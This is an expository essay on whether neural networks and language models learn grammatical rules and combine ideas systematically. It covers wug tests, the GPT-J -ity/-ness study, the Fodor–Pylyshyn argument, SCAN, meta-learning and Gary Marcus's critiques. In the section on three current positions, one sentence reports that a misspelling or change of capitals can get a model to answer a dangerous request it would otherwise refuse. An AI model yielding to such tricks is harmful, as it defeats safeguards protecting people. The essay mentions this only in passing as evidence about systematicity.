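Large language models learn from ordinary text, not from matched pairs of verb stems and past tenses, so it is reasonable to ask whether they can inflect an invented word at all. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models for the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. The researchers also tested 40 native speakers of each language. In a typical item, they described one "sottle" in a garden, then another, and asked what there were two of.

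Speakers scored 84.8% in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English. BERT, a much older model, failed almost completely in every language. Excluding BERT, the models were as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English.

People lost some points for reasons unrelated to grammar. They made typing errors, answered "yes", or wrote "computer" for "fomputer", so some of the models' lead in English comes from people's careless mistakes. The scoring also wrongly penalised both people and models for giving "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", although it follows "fungi" exactly.

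The test was also easy in one way, because Pantelidou and colleagues made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one, as in "bocket" and "rospital". A learner that copied the plural of the closest real word would do very well. The results show that these models can produce the right form of a new word, which the 1986 network could not do reliably, but the test did not measure how they would treat a word unlike any real one.

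Pantelidou and colleagues were mainly interested in what makes a language hard for models. A language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than a measure of its grammatical complexity. The models did worst in Catalan, which is about as complex as Spanish by that measure but has 8 million speakers, compared with 488 million for Spanish. A plausible explanation is that models see less Catalan text, but this rests on four languages and on the assumption that the number of speakers tracks the amount of training text.

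### Why GPT-J chose "pepulativeness"

Testing whether a model generalises as people do requires a case where applying a rule and comparing with known words give different answers. The English endings -ity and -ness provide one. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous can take either.

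Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, made up 50 adjectives of each of these four types. They tested the language model GPT-J because its training text is public, which let them fit two simple models to the same text for comparison. One was the 2003 rule learner. The other stored every known word and chose the ending whose words were most similar to the new adjective.

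For "pepulative", the rule learner predicted "pepulativity", because -ity is the more reliable ending after -tive. GPT-J predicted "pepulativeness", and so did the similarity model when it counted every occurrence of every word. Many of the known adjectives most similar to "pepulative" have common nouns in -ness, and these outweighed the general trend toward -ity. For example, the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

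For -able and -ish, the rule and similarity models matched GPT-J equally well. For -ous, the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J on 70% of the adjectives and the best rule model on 66%. For -ive, the figures were 69% and 66%, a gap that could be due to chance. Overall, similarity had a modest advantage, weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

Hofmann and colleagues also argued from word frequency. If a model forms "selfishness" by rule, its confidence in the word should not depend on how often the word appears in the training text. But GPT-J was always more confident about common words than rare ones, even for the most regular endings, and the effect was larger where the endings were more mixed. The researchers concluded that GPT-J uses no rules here at all. Their evidence counts against a model that builds every regular form afresh, but it is weaker against one that has a rule and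 also remembers common words, which is what Pinker and Ullman proposed for people in 2002.

Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers to choose between -ity and -ness for each adjective, then measured how often each model agreed with the majority.

| Adjectives ending in | Similarity model counting each word once | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
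| -ive | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 50% | 40% |

GPT-4 did worse on the difficult adjectives than guessing between the two endings, which would give 50%. The most human-like model was the simple one that ignored how often words occur. Hofmann and colleagues think that people generalise from their vocabulary, in which "manipulativeness" is a single entry, while language models generalise from running text, in which each of its 1,544 occurrences counts. Kirov and Cotterell had avoided this problem by listing each verb once, which can't be done for a model that learns from ordinary text.

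GPT-4 was larger and newer than GPT-J but less like people. Two models are too few to establish whether larger models are generally less like people, and both were old by 2026.

Some evidence on newer models comes from *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include giving GPT-5.4 invented adjectives built like "asleep". English speakers avoid putting such adjectives before a noun, so they say "the child who is asleep", not "the asleep child". GPT-5.4 recognised 19 of the 20 invented adjectives of this kind as restricted and all 20 ordinary ones as ordinary. It also sorted every invented verb into the right class from context. The paper nevertheless concludes that models do not "preempt", linguists' term for avoiding one wording because another has taken its place. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) similarly finds that language models show little of people's sensitivity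 to the parts of invented words.

### How a model chooses between "a" and "an"

These studies use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, instead examined the internals of three small language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which, like the choice among the three sounds of -ed, depends on a neighbouring sound. The models receive no audio, and spelling is not always a reliable guide to the sound, as in "an hour" and "a university".

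A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Kim and Lee looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted the weights on about 9,000 words whose spelling and sound agree, then tested them only on exceptions such as "hour". The sum classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed this sum from every word, they could no longer recover the distinction from what was left, so each model had stored it in a single direction, meaning one fixed combination of the numbers.

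They then devised an unusual wug test. Instead of inventing a spelling, they invented the list of numbers itself:

$$z(\alpha)=\tilde z+\alpha\,\mathbf d$$

Here $\tilde z$ is a random but realistic list with the vowel information removed, $\mathbf d$ is the direction they had found, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the invented word counts as beginning with a vowel. They put the word in a Chinese sentence, which contains no "a" or "an", and had the models translate it into English. As they raised $\alpha$, the models switched from "a" to "an". Because the word was invented, the models could not have memorised its article.

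Kim and Lee found that when a model is about to produce an article, its internal state already contains a forecast of the noun that will follow. In examples where the model went on to predict the noun correctly, that noun was among the forecast's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When they altered the vowel information in the forecast, the article flipped in 84% to 90% of cases at the most responsive layer. They found comparable directions in models of Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

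When asked outright whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound, however, the models gave answers that barely followed $\alpha$. A model can therefore use a distinction correctly without being able to report it, so asking a model about its grammar is a poor way to test what it has learned.

Kim and Lee call the behaviour "rule-like" but say that their experiments cannot show whether the models apply a symbolic rule. The behaviour does partly resemble one. A single property, shared by thousands of words, determines the article regardless of a word's other properties, even for words the models have never encountered. A pattern associator has nothing so general. But a rule would choose "an" before a vowel as firmly as "a" before a consonant, whereas the models' preference for "an" was weaker, probably because "a" is far more common in English text.

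## The argument that networks cannot think systematically

Forming a past tense changes a single word, but people also combine words into sentences and ideas into thoughts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks could not explain how people do this. They thought Pinker and Prince had made much the stronger case in the past tense debate. Their own argument was that networks had the wrong structure to be a theory of the mind, so it did not depend on how well any network scored.

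### From "John loves the girl" to "the girl loves John"

Any native speaker of English who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and claimed that thought has it too. Nobody is able to think that John loves the girl but unable to think that the girl loves John. They were willing to bet that most animals are the same, so that if you can teach an animal to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, you can also teach it to choose one in which the triangle is larger. Reasoning is systematic too. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can still do it when the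 sentence also mentions Susan.

Their argument has five premises:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind must explain why minds are systematic and not merely allow them to be.
3. Symbols explain it. If the thought that John loves the girl is an arrangement of symbols for John, loving and the girl, a mind that can have this thought already has all the parts of the thought that the girl loves John.
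4. Networks without symbols do not explain it. In such a network, one unit or pattern of units stands for the thought that John loves the girl, and another stands for the thought that the girl loves John. Neither contains a part that stands for John, so a network could easily have one and lack the other.
5. A network can be wired to store symbols and operate on them, but then it implements a symbolic system and is not an alternative to one.

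*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the debate, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they offer no alternative to it.

The labels in a diagram of a network are not a good objection to the fourth premise. A unit might be labelled "John loves the girl", but the label is only there for the reader, and the network would run in exactly the same way without it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, made a better objection. They pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks, so the disagreement between the two sides could not mainly be about whether structure was needed.

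The third premise is also weaker than it looks. A programmer could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" can only be the subject of a sentence, and that system would have the kind of gap that people don't have. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a symbolic theory needs special restrictions to produce such gaps, whereas networks normally have them. That seems right, but it means that symbols make systematicity likely without guaranteeing it.

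### Why a good score does not settle the argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn were making a claim about how to explain the mind, not about what networks can do in principle. They accepted that a network can carry out the operations of a digital computer, and they had "no principled objection" to treating networks as a theory of how the brain implements symbols.

This makes the argument hard to refute with test results. A network that passes every test of systematicity is still compatible with the fifth premise, because it may be implementing a symbolic system. Someone would have to examine the network's internal workings to find out. A low score is more informative, since the fourth premise leads us to expect one.

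One systematic network without symbols would not be enough either, because of the second premise. A designer could decide that every network with a unit for "John loves the girl" must also have one for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in advance that this only stipulates the result. They wanted a mechanism that makes networks systematic, and the only one they knew of was building the network's states out of symbols.

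### Smolensky's tensor products

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky presented a way to give a network's states structure without a separate unit for every combination of ideas. He published the full version in 1990. McCoy and colleagues explain that the method treats any structure as a set of fillers (the things in it), each paired with a role (the position it occupies).

The phrases "boat house" and "house boat" show why roles are necessary. A boat house is a shed for boats, and a house boat is a boat that people live in. Suppose a network represents each word with two numbers:

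$$\text{boat}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{house}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

If the network represents a phrase by adding up its words, both phrases come out as 3 and 4, and the difference in meaning is lost. Smolensky's method gives each position its own numbers as well, for example (1, 1) for the first word and (1, −1) for the second. It then binds each word to its position with a tensor product (written ⊗), which multiplies every number for the word by every number for the position:

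$$\text{boat}\otimes\text{first}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{house}\otimes\text{second}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two grids gives the code for "boat house". Doing the same with the words swapped gives the code for "house boat":

$$\text{boat house}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{house boat}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

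The two phrases now have different codes, and the network can recover either word. To find the first word of "boat house", it multiplies each row by the numbers for the first position, adds up the row and halves the result. The top row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the bottom row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the numbers for "boat". The same steps with the numbers for the second position give 1 and 3, the numbers for "house".

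This seems to offer a way out of the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that in a symbolic system, the symbol for a whole literally contains the symbols for its parts. No part of the grid for "boat house" is the code for "boat", because each of the grid's four numbers mixes both words. Yet the code still supports systematicity, because a network that can represent "boat house" this way has everything it needs to represent "house boat".

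A critic can reply that if the parts can be recovered exactly, the grid is just an unusual way of storing symbols. The critic can also object that Smolensky chose the tensor product, and that networks in general don't have to use it. Other modellers proposed their own networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) concluded that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. In 1990, Smolensky did not think existing learning procedures were powerful enough for a network to learn such codes for language, but he suggested that networks might one day do so without being designed to.

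### SCAN, a small language for testing networks

For a long time, both sides relied mostly on thought experiments. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a practical test called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. SCAN's 13 words combine into 20,910 commands.

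Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tried 180 variations on the design. The best design got 99.8% right when it was trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right. The test commands were new, but all their parts had appeared many times in the training data in similar combinations.

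The networks did badly on two other tests. In one, they trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions, then had to carry out commands that take 24 to 48. The best design averaged 20.8% correct, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest of the new sequences. Telling it exactly how many actions to produce raised its score only to 60.2%, so stopping too soon was not its only problem.

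The other test was closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The networks learned "jump" only as a command by itself, but they learned "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. They then had to carry out commands like "jump twice", and they nearly always failed. A person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately knows what "dax twice" means.

A follow-up study, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), traces the failure to the way the networks generalise. A network can use a new verb the way it uses "walk" only if its internal codes for the two verbs are similar. Because "jump" had never appeared in the same contexts as "walk", the network had not learned a similar code for it. The study also tested new arrangements of familiar words, and the networks did better on these but still did not apply the rules reliably. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did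 better than recurrent ones. But their errors followed no pattern, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), so they had not fully learned any of the rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted arbitrary gaps of this kind.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the systematic generalisation it was designed to test. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, networks that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

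### Practice at learning new words

The networks in the "jump" test had no experience of using a word they had met only once. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network that experience. They trained a small standard transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tiny languages instead of one. In each language, the network received some example phrases with their meanings and had to interpret new phrases. Word meanings changed between languages, so memorising them was useless. The network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples, which is why researchers call this kind of training meta-learning.

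Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 adults on a language that neither had encountered. Words such as "dax" and "wif" stood for coloured circles, and other words repeated or rearranged them. If "dax" is a red circle, "dax fep" is three red circles. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so if "lug" is a blue circle, "dax kiki lug" is a blue circle and then a red one. After seeing 14 examples, the adults and the network interpreted new phrases, some longer than any of the examples.

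| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new phrases | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Phrases with longer answers than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them, which makes the close match in the top row less remarkable. When they instead took the network's single best answer to each question, their most systematic run got everything right. The more important result is that the network could interpret a new language from 14 examples with its weights fixed.

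Networks trained in the same way solved the SCAN tests that earlier networks had failed. The table compares this training with standard training of the same type of network.

| What was new in the test | Standard training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| "Around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
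| "Opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

Meta-learning did not help with longer sequences of actions, where the network got every command wrong. But a large language model had already solved that test in 2022, when Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave it 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones before answering. It got at least 99% right on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer sequences.

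The 2023 experiment partly supports both sides. The same type of network did very badly at using "jump" after standard training and almost perfectly after meta-learning, so its systematicity came from practice rather than its architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that this architecture does not guarantee systematicity. But they had also said that nobody had a mechanism to propose other than symbols, and practice is one. It is unclear whether people become systematic in the same way. Lake and Baroni admit that no child trains on thousands of miniature grammars, though they note that children get better at learning words as they grow. They also tested only the network's behaviour, so it could have been implementing symbols.

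### The re-analysis of 2025

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 2023 network and concluded that it was not systematic after all. They agree that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but they think a training method that reliably produced such networks would. They therefore looked for cases where the method had failed.

Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 miniature languages to check the network's progress. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of these used a combination of operations that had already appeared in training, ignoring which invented word went with which meaning. The network might therefore have memorised common combinations and learned only to match them to new words. This seriously weakens the test on the 200 languages, but it does not affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni had made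 sure that no training language matched the one used in that comparison, even with the words and colours relabelled.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on every question and looked at the languages on which it did worst. Its three lowest scores were 41%, 52% and 54%. In the language with the lowest score, one word meant "twice" and another "thrice". Several examples showed what "thrice" did, but the only example of "twice" combined the two words, so that a circle "thrice twice" became six circles. A careful reader can work out that if "thrice" makes three circles, "twice" must double them. The network often treated "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

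It is fair to call that unsystematic, but it is harder to say how far it falls short of people. The three scores are the lowest of 200, nobody tested people on the same languages, and the language with the lowest score was ambiguous in places. For example, "red before blue twice" could mean repeating only the blue circle or both circles. Woydt and colleagues also seem to have used the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained to make some mistakes. Even so, a network that gets about a fifth of the questions wrong in one language and well over half wrong in another has not learned a general skill as reliably as the 2023 results suggested.

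Tests of one tiny network cannot establish the paper's broader conclusion that modern approaches in general do not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's criteria. Woydt and colleagues themselves attribute part of the problem to the network having to answer in one go, without being able to check its guess against the examples, and they call language models that reason in steps an important advance.

### Three current positions

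| | Do networks combine ideas systematically? | Does a theory of the mind need symbols? |
|---|---|---|
| Woydt and colleagues | No, because they still make errors that follow no rule | Yes, and networks will need them too |
| Griffiths and colleagues | To a large extent, though still less well than people | Yes, to describe the problems that minds solve, but not necessarily how they solve them |
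| McCoy and colleagues | Their internal states are systematic, but they often mishandle new combinations | Yes, and symbols also describe the process, though only approximately |

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake and McCoy, think that large language models now do what Fodor and Pylyshyn took as proof that a system uses symbols. The models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination they are unlikely to have seen in training. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. Models are still unsystematic in some ways. A misspelling or a change of capitals can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. People are also unsystematic in some ways and, like models, judge an argument's logic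 less accurately when they have beliefs about its subject.

Griffiths and colleagues still want symbols in psychology. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind has to solve and the steps by which it solves it, and they use symbols to describe the problem and neural networks to describe the steps. For example, "add -ed to the stem" may correctly describe what an English speaker has to achieve, even if no step in the speaker's brain applies that rule.

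### Looking for symbols inside a language model

McCoy and colleagues disagree about the steps. They think symbols also help to describe what happens inside a network, and they tested this with Smolensky's tensor products. (Smolensky is one of the authors.) Their method has four steps:

1. They give a network an input, such as "The spy helped the poet", and record its internal states, which are long lists of numbers.
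2. They guess which fillers and roles the states contain, for example "spy" as the subject.
3. They fit a formula that builds each state out of those pairs. In symbols, the state is $W\left(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\right)+b$, where $f_i$ holds the numbers for a filler, $r_i$ holds the numbers for its role, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result.
4. They replace the network's own states with the output of the formula and see whether the network still gives the right answer.

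With suitable roles, it usually does. In tests of the method on GPT-OSS, using six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, the largest average drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points.

The formula's success is informative because it could have failed. When McCoy and colleagues gave every word the same role, which ignores word order, the fit was much worse. They also tested the formula on small networks that rearranged lists of letters. One scheme defined each letter's role by its two neighbours, like the three-sound pieces in the 1986 past tense network. It had 729 roles but did worse than a scheme with only 21, which counted each letter's position from both ends of the list.

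A good fit alone does not show that the network uses this structure, so they also edited the states. To change a filler, they subtracted the numbers for one pair and added the numbers for another. After GPT-OSS had received −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8 in its states, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. They also kept the word and changed its role, as in the earlier example of the clever doctor and the lawyer. This worked 98% of the time for adjectives and 95.8% of the time for whole relative clauses, such as "who recommended the astronauts".

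Another experiment addresses the fourth premise of the 1988 argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered a network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". They objected that the two units would have nothing in common, so the presence of one would be no reason to expect the other. A language model could in theory store each pair of a word and a role separately in this way. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to data that left out certain pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject, and then used it to predict the model's states for those pairs. The predictions were far better than chance in nearly every case, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception. That could happen only if the model's state for "scientist as subject" shares its parts with the states for "scientist" in other roles and for other subjects.

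However, the researchers hid those pairs only from their formula. The language model's training text presumably contained "scientist" as a subject many times. The experiment therefore shows that the model stores familiar combinations systematically, but not that it can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail on new combinations. In a study from 2020, networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured states only for combinations in its training data. If so, a large language model looks systematic partly because its training text omits few common combinations.

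### Why neither elimination nor implementation

McCoy and colleagues reject the idea that psychology can eliminate symbols, because editing the symbols in a network changes its behaviour as a symbolic theory predicts. They also reject plain implementation, because the failed edits and blurred states described earlier suggest that the symbols are only approximate. They think the blurring may even be useful, because it could let a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns common in language.

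Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a noisy implementation is still an implementation. They had explained human error in much the same way, blaming limited memory rather than a lack of rules when people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". McCoy and colleagues would have a strong answer if they could show that the departures from symbols are useful in ways that no symbolic theory can describe, but they acknowledge that the departures could instead be noise. Until this is settled, their evidence is strong against eliminating symbols but only moderate against the view that networks implement them.

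The demand for a mechanism has also been only partly met. Nobody built tensor products into GPT-OSS, so training must have produced the structure, much as Smolensky imagined in 1990. But the model learned from text written by people, whose sentences are already systematic. McCoy and colleagues accept that the structure might not have emerged without such text. If so, language models show how a network can acquire systematicity from systematic speakers, but they don't explain how those speakers became systematic.

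## Gary Marcus on variables, and his forecasts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about the structure of thoughts was hard to test. The psychologist Gary Marcus found a simpler task, copying, that many networks got wrong for a reason anyone could check. Marcus had studied children's "comed" errors with Pinker, his teacher at MIT. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that one popular class of networks could not learn rules with variables. He later became a prominent critic of AI companies and moved from claims about a class of networks to forecasts with specific dates about AI in general.

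### Copying a number that ends in 1

Marcus sets a small puzzle in *Relations between Variables*, the book's third chapter. A learner gets four examples and one test:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Almost everyone answers 1111, although 1110 fits the examples just as well because every output so far has ended in 0. Marcus trained a network with four input units, a hidden layer and four output units on numbers ending in 0, then gave it 1111. It generally answered 1110.

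The arithmetic of training explains why. Backpropagation changes the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,\delta_i\,a_j$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $a_j$ is the activity of the sending unit, and $\delta_i$ measures how far, and in which direction, the receiving unit should change. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta_i$ is 0.3. If the sending unit is on, the weight grows by 0.03. If it is off, the change is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0, which is nothing. The input unit for the last digit was off in every example, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values however long the training lasts.

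The output units pose a separate problem, because the correction to the weights into each one depends only on that unit's own error. Marcus calls this "training independence". Three of the units learn to copy, but their corrections don't change the weights into the fourth. Practice on three digits may improve the codes in the hidden layer that all four units share, but the fourth unit must still learn separately what to do with those codes. Its target is always 0, so it learns only to stay off.

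A second experiment showed that the unused input unit did not explain the failure. Marcus added a switch to the input. When the switch was on, the network had to copy the number, and when it was off, the network had to invert it, turning every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, then to copy only those ending in 0. The last input digit had now been a 1 many times during training, but the network still could not copy 1111.

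Marcus did not think backpropagation was at fault. Based on the examples, the chance of a final 1 was zero, so the network's answer was statistically sound, but it wasn't the answer a person would give. He also admitted that people don't always generalise so freely. In one experiment, people pointing at targets with a mouse learned to correct for secretly altered feedback, but the correction was weaker for targets farther from where they had practised. A network that learns each place separately might be a better model of that behaviour.

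### Which networks the argument covers

The failure depends on how the network encodes the number. Marcus's network had one unit for each digit. A designer could instead represent the whole number as the activity level of a single input unit, connected to a single output unit. With a weight of 1, this network copies any number. Training can change only that weight, so a few examples are enough to teach the network to copy or double a number such as 3,252. However, it cannot learn arbitrary pairs, such as names and telephone numbers. Marcus counts this network as implementing a rule.

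He therefore rejected both the simple claim that multilayer networks "cannot represent rules" and the opposite claim that they always contain hidden ones. His argument covered networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation or a similar procedure. *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) had already restricted it to the class "that is currently popular" and suggested that an architecture for manipulating symbols might avoid the limit. His claim is limited to one class of networks, and it is well drawn because he specified which networks fail and why.

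It also shows designers how to avoid the problem. If all the digits share one set of weights, whatever the network learns about copying the first digit applies to the last. Convolutional networks share weights this way, and transformers use the same weights on every word of a text.

Language models have another advantage. Marcus had trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", with a separate unit for each word, and it could not complete "a blicket is a ...". A language model usually receives an unfamiliar word as several pieces that each occurred many times in training, so its input seldom involves an untrained unit. Marcus's 2001 argument is still right about the class of networks it covers, but today's most important networks mostly avoid the conditions it describes.

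A version of the problem did appear in language models. In the book, Marcus pointed out that a network with a separate unit for each person could learn that Dweezil is Moon's sibling without inferring that Moon is Dweezil's. When researchers found similar gaps in language models in 2023, Marcus recognised the old failure. A model might have learned that Tom is Mary Lee's son and yet, "without special prompting", be unable to infer that Mary Lee is Tom's mother. If a prompt can bring out the inference, the gap is in what the model stored during training, and the model can still reason about the relation when it is in the prompt.

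### "Ga ti ga" and the networks offered in reply

Copying binary digits is an artificial task, so in 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old babies. The babies listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences". Some heard the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard sentences of entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The babies looked longer at a flashing light when the loudspeaker beside it played the pattern that was new to them.

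The babies could not have relied on familiar syllables, because the test sentences contained none. They also weren't just noticing whether a sentence contained a doubled syllable, since other babies could tell AAB from ABB, both of which contain one. Marcus concluded that babies can learn a pattern in which A and B are variables. A recurrent network failed on the same task.

Several modellers responded with networks that succeeded. Jeffrey Elman first trained his network extensively to judge whether each syllable matched the one before. Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale represented the syllables by numbers on a scale of sonority, which is roughly how open and resonant a sound is. Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley then disputed whether that network had learned the pattern.

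Neither success refutes the class-bound claim. Elman gave his network direct practice at recognizing sameness, and Shultz and Bale's numerical encoding is close to the kind Marcus had exempted. But both results weaken the inference that the babies succeeded because they have symbols in their heads. A seven-month-old has had months of practice at noticing that two sounds are the same. Practice looks like an even better explanation now than it did in 1999, because Lake and Baroni's 2023 network interpreted new words after practice on thousands of tiny languages.

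### Twenty-one past tense networks

Marcus also surveyed 21 networks built to form past tenses. He found that they did better the closer they came to a rule plus a memory, especially if they had a way to copy a stem and add an ending. He complained that researchers had come to ask whether any network could form the past tense. He thought they would learn little about mental rules from a success, because the network might have implemented a rule, perhaps without its designer noticing. He wanted them to ask which design features the successful networks shared.

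Audiences kept mistaking Marcus for an opponent of all neural networks, and he protested in the book that he was "opposed only to a particular subset of the possible connectionist models".

Kirov and Cotterell's 2018 network loosely fits Marcus's generalisation. Its attention mechanism lets it draw on the stem sound by sound as it produces the past tense, which makes copying much easier to learn, although the network has no built-in copy operation.

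### From one class of networks to deep learning

In 2018, Marcus published a critical appraisal of deep learning, the modern name for training networks with many layers. He listed ten concerns, including its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with hierarchical structure and the unreliability of its answers. He concluded that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as flexible as a person. He was now criticizing a much wider range of networks than in 2001, including convolutional networks and others that share weights, to which the copying argument does not apply in its original form. The appraisal was partly a forecast, because it concerned what future systems would need.

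In early 2020, Marcus published questions about everyday situations that GPT-2 had got wrong. He described GPT-2 as a vast experiment on John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and said that so far the idea had failed. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list of mistakes by GPT-3. In one example, a lawyer finds that his suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean, and GPT-3 has him wear the bathing suit to court.

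The mistakes were real and showed that those models lacked something people have, but they could not show that larger models would lack it too. The 2001 argument used equations to explain why more training would not help, while the lists of mistakes came with no such explanation.

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his essay of March 2022, made the forecast more explicit. Marcus argued that making networks bigger might soon stop producing gains and that progress would need hybrids of networks and symbols. The forecast that progress would stall failed badly, since AI has advanced enormously since then. The narrower forecast, that scale alone would not be enough, is harder to judge. In February 2025, Fortune ran a column by Marcus with the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" in its title. The best systems since then have used more than scale, including extra training in reasoning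 and tools such as proof checkers. But those additions mostly extended deep learning, and few resemble the symbolic machinery Marcus had in mind.

### Three counter-readings

The blogger nostalgebraist had read *The Algebraic Mind* with enthusiasm as a teenager, and in 2019 used it against its author. The book had taught that a network can manipulate symbols without looking symbolic. Yet in 2019 Marcus was writing that deep learning had no "direct way of handling compositionality", the building of a sentence's meaning from its parts. GPT-2 wrote fluent, grammatical English. Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-2 had whatever such writing requires, or the requirement was not one after all. Linguists should find either answer fascinating, and Marcus and Pinker seemed uninterested. (Nostalgebraist had also given GPT-2 the wug test, with equivocal results.)

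A year later, nostalgebraist retracted some of this. The essay had suggested that transformers were the kind of structured network Marcus had asked for in 2001, but Marcus had wanted designers to build in knowledge about language, and transformers have none built in. Transformers also no longer seemed specially suited to language, because they had turned out to work well on images and mathematics too. These corrections don't undermine the essay's main argument. They also make GPT-2 a worse result for Marcus's 2001 position than the essay had claimed, because the network succeeded without the design he recommended.

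In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that GPT-3, with about a hundred billion weights, made fewer of the mistakes on Marcus's lists than GPT-2, with about a billion. He saw no reason why this improvement with scale should stop just short of human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, but Alexander declined because he expected the same.

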